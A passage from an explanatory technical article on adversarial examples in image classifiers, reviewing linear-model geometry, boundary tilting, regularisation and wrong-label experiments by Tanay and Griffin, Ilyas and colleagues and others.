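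These attacks are irreducible under the paper's assumptions, but may not be under others. If the entries of w\* can take only a few values, or most of them are zero, enough data can make exact recovery possible even when n and d grow in proportion. If n grows faster than d, the angle between the best method's estimate and w\* shrinks to zero.

Ordinary training can leave more misalignment than the data require, even when the labels are free of noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, had already studied perturbations perpendicular to the true weight vector. Their clearest result is for linear regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. Let P be the length of the error in the learned weights along w\*, and O the length of the error perpendicular to it. With variance 1 in every direction,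 the mean squared error without an attack is P² + O². A label-preserving ℓ2 attack can add εO to the size of every prediction error, which raises the mean squared error to

P² + (1 + ε²)O² + ε√(8/π) × O√(P² + O²)

O therefore matters more than P under attack. When there are many more coordinates than examples, an ℓ2 penalty on the weights reduces O faster than it increases P. The best penalty is vanishingly small without an attack, but well above zero with ε = 0.4. Donhauser and colleagues found a similar benefit in classification, where robustly trained logistic regression did better under attack with a penalty than when it fitted every training example.

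### More features than the task needs

Extra features can make a linear classifier more or less vulnerable, depending on which error one measures. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro study a model in which the labels depend on d hidden coordinates and the classifier sees p noisy features. If p is larger than d, each hidden coordinate appears in one feature and the remaining features are pure noise. The attacker changes the hidden coordinates. The study uses the best penalty and training budget for each setting.

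Over the plotted range, the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error stay about level or rise slightly as p grows relative to n. The consistent robust error falls because the noise in each feature of the model has variance 1/p, so a larger p makes the informative features less noisy. The classifier then makes fewer mistakes without an attack, which more than offsets any increase in the inputs it misclassifies only under attack. In the formulas for extremely large p, however, the consistent robust error rises and the consistent boundary error falls.

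They repeated the test with a small neural network instead of the linear classifier, raising p from 1,000 to 16,000, and found the same pattern as in the plotted range. They also tested images of handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST and of sandals and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. On these images, the consistent boundary error rose with p, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data.

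To determine which changes preserve the label in the image experiments, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to features computed from the images and treated its answers, rather than the original labels, as the truth. The results therefore don't show how many label-preserving attacks there would be if people judged the altered images.

### Half-black images and images of a line

The half-black and half-white images pass all three tests. Every image is 35.4 from the boundary, and κ is about 76, so ρ is nearly half of κ. Each image's mirror image belongs to the other class. If the true rule classifies images by the total brightness of their right half, w and w\* are parallel and no label-preserving attack exists.

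The images are consistent with more than one true rule, however. Because the right half is always a single shade, a rule that used only its upper part would also label every image correctly. If that part were half of the right side, w would be 45° from w\*, and an attacker could reach the learned boundary by turning the lower part from white to black. This is an ℓ2 change of 50, large enough for anyone to notice, so the classifier is robust under either rule.

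When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with random pixels, the hard-margin SVM had a tilting angle of about 87°. If the brightness of the right half is still the true rule, φ is also 87°, and an attacker who must preserve the label needs a perturbation only about 0.1% larger, so this SVM is fragile by every criterion. The soft-margin SVM had a tilting angle of only about 3°. A label-preserving attack on one of the uncorrupted images would need an ℓ2 change of about 700, which is impossible because two images with 10,000 pixels between 0 and 1 are at most 100 apart.

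The criteria give different results for images of a single line. With 25 pixels and a brightness shift of 0.02, every image is 0.1 from the boundary of the classifier that sums the pixels, while κ is about 2.8. This classifier is therefore fragile under Fawzi and colleagues' criterion. It is also fragile under the mirror test, because reflection leaves a vertical line vertical. The label-preserving criterion can't be applied until the true rule is specified.

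If the direction of the line defines the class, the true rule isn't linear and the formula with sin φ doesn't apply, but we can check the attack directly. For images of two by two pixels, the orientation score given earlier was (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃). Darkening every pixel equally leaves both differences unchanged, so it doesn't affect the true score. It is also the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the brightness classifier on a vertical line. The attacker therefore doesn't need a larger change to preserve the label, and the classifier is as vulnerable as the distance to its boundary suggests.

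If brightness defines the class, the brightness classifier is the true rule. An attacker who darkens a vertical-line image until the classifier's answer changes has moved it into the other class, so no label-preserving attack of any size exists. The orientation classifier now has adversarial examples. The smallest attack on it has an ℓ2 size of 0.71 and keeps the total brightness the same, because it raises one pixel by as much as it lowers another. The orientation classifier is still much harder to fool than the brightness classifier was when orientation defined the class.

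Both rules label every image in the dataset correctly, so collecting more images of the same kind can't show which one is right. That depends on where the labels come from. If a person sorted the images by the direction of the line, the brightness classifier has learned a feature that only happens to correlate with the label, and Fawzi and colleagues are right to call it fragile. If the labels record which of two cameras took each picture, and one camera produces slightly brighter images, the same classifier is correct, and a tiny change in brightness should change its output.

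## What the linear results explain about deep networks

Researchers who analysed linear classifiers to explain deep networks drew different conclusions. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that networks are fragile because they behave too linearly. Fawzi and colleagues inferred that networks are not flexible enough for their tasks. Tanay and Griffin suspected almost the opposite, that networks overfit their training data through a nonlinear form of boundary tilting.

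### Networks that are linear close up

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Near any given image, the same units stay active, so the network's score is a linear function of the pixels there. Tanay and Griffin use this to extend the distance formula to a two-class network with score s(x):

distance to the boundary ≈ |s(x)| / ‖∇s(x)‖₂

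In a deep network, the gradient ∇s(x), which lists how fast the score changes with each pixel, replaces the weight vector w. The formula is exact only if the nearest boundary point lies in the same linear region as the image.

Goodfellow and his co-authors' main evidence was that one small step along the signs of the gradient often changes a network's answer. The linear approximation is therefore good enough for an attacker to use, which explains why attacks on networks take little computation. But small changes are enough to fool a linear classifier only when its gradient is large compared with its score, and local linearity doesn't explain why this is true of networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, adds that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and that less linear networks are no more robust.

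### Depth and flexibility

The class-mean bound has no direct equivalent for deep networks, so Fawzi and colleagues tested their inference by experiment. On CIFAR-10, adding a second layer clearly improved robustness, but adding a third layer or more filters hardly did. For VGG-16 and VGG-19, two much deeper networks trained on ImageNet, the average perturbation needed to change the label was about 0.3% of the image's norm.

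Depth is an imperfect measure of flexibility because extra filters also let a network represent more functions. A better test is whether a fragile network's architecture could have represented a robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in two ways. Ordinary training gave 95.3% standard accuracy, but adversarial perturbations within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reduced accuracy to 0.0%. This budget is a root-mean-square change of about 0.9% of the brightness range. Robust training gave 90.8% standard accuracy and 70.9% robust accuracy under the same budget.

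ResNet-50 is therefore flexible enough to be far more robust than ordinary training makes it. The robust network is still 4.5 percentage points less accurate on unmodified images, which might be due to inflexibility, a conflict in the data or a shortage of training examples. Deep networks can also fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, which Tanay and Griffin take as a sign that the networks have too little regularisation.

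### The case for overfitting

The perturbations that fool a linear SVM on images of 3s and 7s are faint and noise-like, as GoogLeNet's are, only when the SVM overfits. Tanay and Griffin hypothesised from this visual resemblance that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also of type 2, the kind that comes from useless tilt, and that suitable regularisation might remove them.

This is suggestive, but perturbations that look alike can have different causes. People can't tell by looking at a noise-like pattern whether its fine detail helps to identify the class.

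In 2018, Tanay and Griffin tested the idea on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using all ten MNIST digits. They trained two versions that differed only in weight decay, which was 0.0001 in one and 0.1 in the other. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so acts as an ℓ2 penalty.

The network with more weight decay had a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the other, and its training and test errors were about equal. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the outputs of both networks to give each a median confidence of 0.95 before attacking them. They then altered one random image of each digit until each network classified it as the next digit with similar confidence. The network with more weight decay needed larger perturbations, and these were easier to interpret.

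Regularisation can make a small network more accurate and more robust, but the comparison was mainly visual and used ten images, and the paper does not report robust accuracy. Goodfellow and his co-authors had less success with an ℓ1 penalty on a different kind of network trained on the same digits. With a coefficient of 0.0025, the network had more than 5% training error, and smaller coefficients gave no regularisation benefit.

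In Tanay and Griffin's experience, weight decay helped less as models became more nonlinear, and they expected a satisfying solution to need "profoundly new ideas". In their 2016 paper, they had already wondered whether deep networks could be regularised at all, since these usually have more adjustable parameters than there are training images.

In another early study, Tanay and colleagues compared two networks that classified photographs of house numbers with the same accuracy, 92.0%. One was fairly robust, while the other responded strongly to directions along which the training images hardly vary, and tiny changes fooled it. Tilt toward these low-variance directions can therefore make a network fragile without affecting its test accuracy, just as it can for a linear classifier. But they had deliberately made the second network sensitive to those directions, so the comparison doesn't show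 how much of this sensitivity ordinary training produces.

### Networks trained on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on perturbed images with the wrong labels to test whether adversarial perturbations exploit only chance patterns in the training set. If so, the perturbations would contain nothing useful for classifying new images.

Ilyas et al. first trained an ordinary network. For each training image, they chose a target class, searched for a small perturbation that made the network assign the image to that class, and labelled the altered image as the target class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was at most 0.5, so an aeroplane labelled "car" would look almost unchanged to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

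The target class was chosen at random in one version of the experiment and was always the next class in a fixed order in the other. Both versions were repeated on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs of animals into nine broad classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
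| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class in order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking figure is 43.7%, although it is lower than 63.3%. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. In the version that gave 43.7%, every aeroplane in the training set, for example, is labelled "car", so a network that learned from what people can see would get every ordinary test image wrong. The new network can only have got its correct answers from the perturbations.

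We can calculate the result of the same experiment for a linear classifier. In the earlier two-Gaussian example with μ = (2, 0.3) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the most accurate classifier relies heavily on the second coordinate, which is fragile but informative. Suppose we move every input an ℓ2 distance of 0.6 in the direction that most favours the opposite class, then give it that class's label. The mean of the new class +1 is about (−1.96, 0.30), so the first coordinate now indicates the wrong class, while the second still indicates the right one. The most accurate classifier for the relabelled data has weights of about (−1.96, 29.9) and labels 92% of the original inputs correctly.

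The result is different if the classifier is tilted towards a coordinate that contains no information about the class. In another earlier example, the class means were (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the standard deviations were 1 and 0.001, and the classifier was tilted by 89° towards the uninformative second coordinate. Suppose we attack this classifier with a budget of 0.104, twice the distance from the class means to its boundary, and relabel the inputs as before. The most accurate classifier for the new data relies almost entirely on the second coordinate and labels only 47% of the original inputs correctly.

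As in the first example, at least some of what the perturbations change in the networks' inputs is real information about the classes, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Tanay and Griffin's geometry can still be right, because the informative coordinate in the first example also has low variance, and the most accurate classifier tilts towards it by 78°. If it is, some of the networks' adversarial examples would be what they call type 1, which comes with a gain in accuracy.

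A weakness of the version with random targets is that a perturbation may slightly strengthen features that people would recognise as belonging to the target class, and a network could learn a little from those. This is less of a concern in the fixed-order version, where the recognisable features of each image consistently favour the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that fragile informative features needn't be the only cause of adversarial examples. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network without containing such features, since a new network can't learn to classify ordinary images from them.

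### Removing fragile features from the data

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to filter fragile features out of the training set. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked another image at random and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of a robustly trained network. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Features that the robust network ignores should then have no consistent relation to the labels.

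A network trained normally on the filtered images reached 85.4% standard accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 21.9% under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 48.2% under a budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% under the smaller budget for a network trained on the original images. Filtering the images with an ordinary network instead gave 87.7% standard accuracy but almost no robustness, so the filtering procedure alone doesn't explain the improvement.

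This is good evidence that much of the fragility depends on which features the training data contain. It is less impressive as a defence, because it requires a robustly trained network and produces one that is much less robust.

Informative fragile features also help explain why a perturbation designed for one network often fools another, even when the two had different training samples. Unlike chance patterns, real patterns would recur across samples, so both networks could learn them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the wrongly labelled images in the fixed-order version. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that did best on ordinary test images.

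### Random features and transformers

Some exact results for linear classifiers extend to simple networks. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2026) uses the model with hidden coordinates and noisy features described in the previous section. Earlier work showed that training a linear classifier on such a model is equivalent to training a two-layer network with a fixed first layer when the numbers of examples, inputs and features grow together.

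This is one reason extra features can reduce vulnerability. Because the attacker can change only the hidden coordinates, putting weight on features that contain only noise makes the scores larger on average without letting the attacker shift them any further. But the noise also makes the scores less reliable, so this protection can reduce accuracy. Because the first layer is fixed, the model can't show which features a deep network would learn, which is the subject of the wrong-label experiment.

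Kumano's 2026 results on linear transformers show that the training objective can cause vulnerability even without overfitting or inflexibility. The transformers learn tasks that are versions of the two-Gaussian model. If the class difference lies along directions with at least two different variances, Kumano proves that ordinary training leaves the robust error above the lowest possible value by a fixed amount. This gap remains even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples of each, so overfitting isn't the cause. It also remains when the transformer has enough layers to reach the lowest robust error, and robust training of the same architecture does approach that error.

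Simulations with 100 coordinates were consistent with this. A ten-layer transformer remained far from the lowest robust error after ordinary training but almost reached it after robust training. Even a two-layer transformer came close with robust training.

Kumano then trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention, the nonlinear kind that language models commonly use, on two-class image tasks. The test classes did not appear in training. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of objects, robust training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% compared with ordinary training, and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. The theorem doesn't cover these transformers, and overfitting to their limited training data may contribute to their fragility. But their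 architecture clearly allows a much more robust classifier than ordinary training produces.
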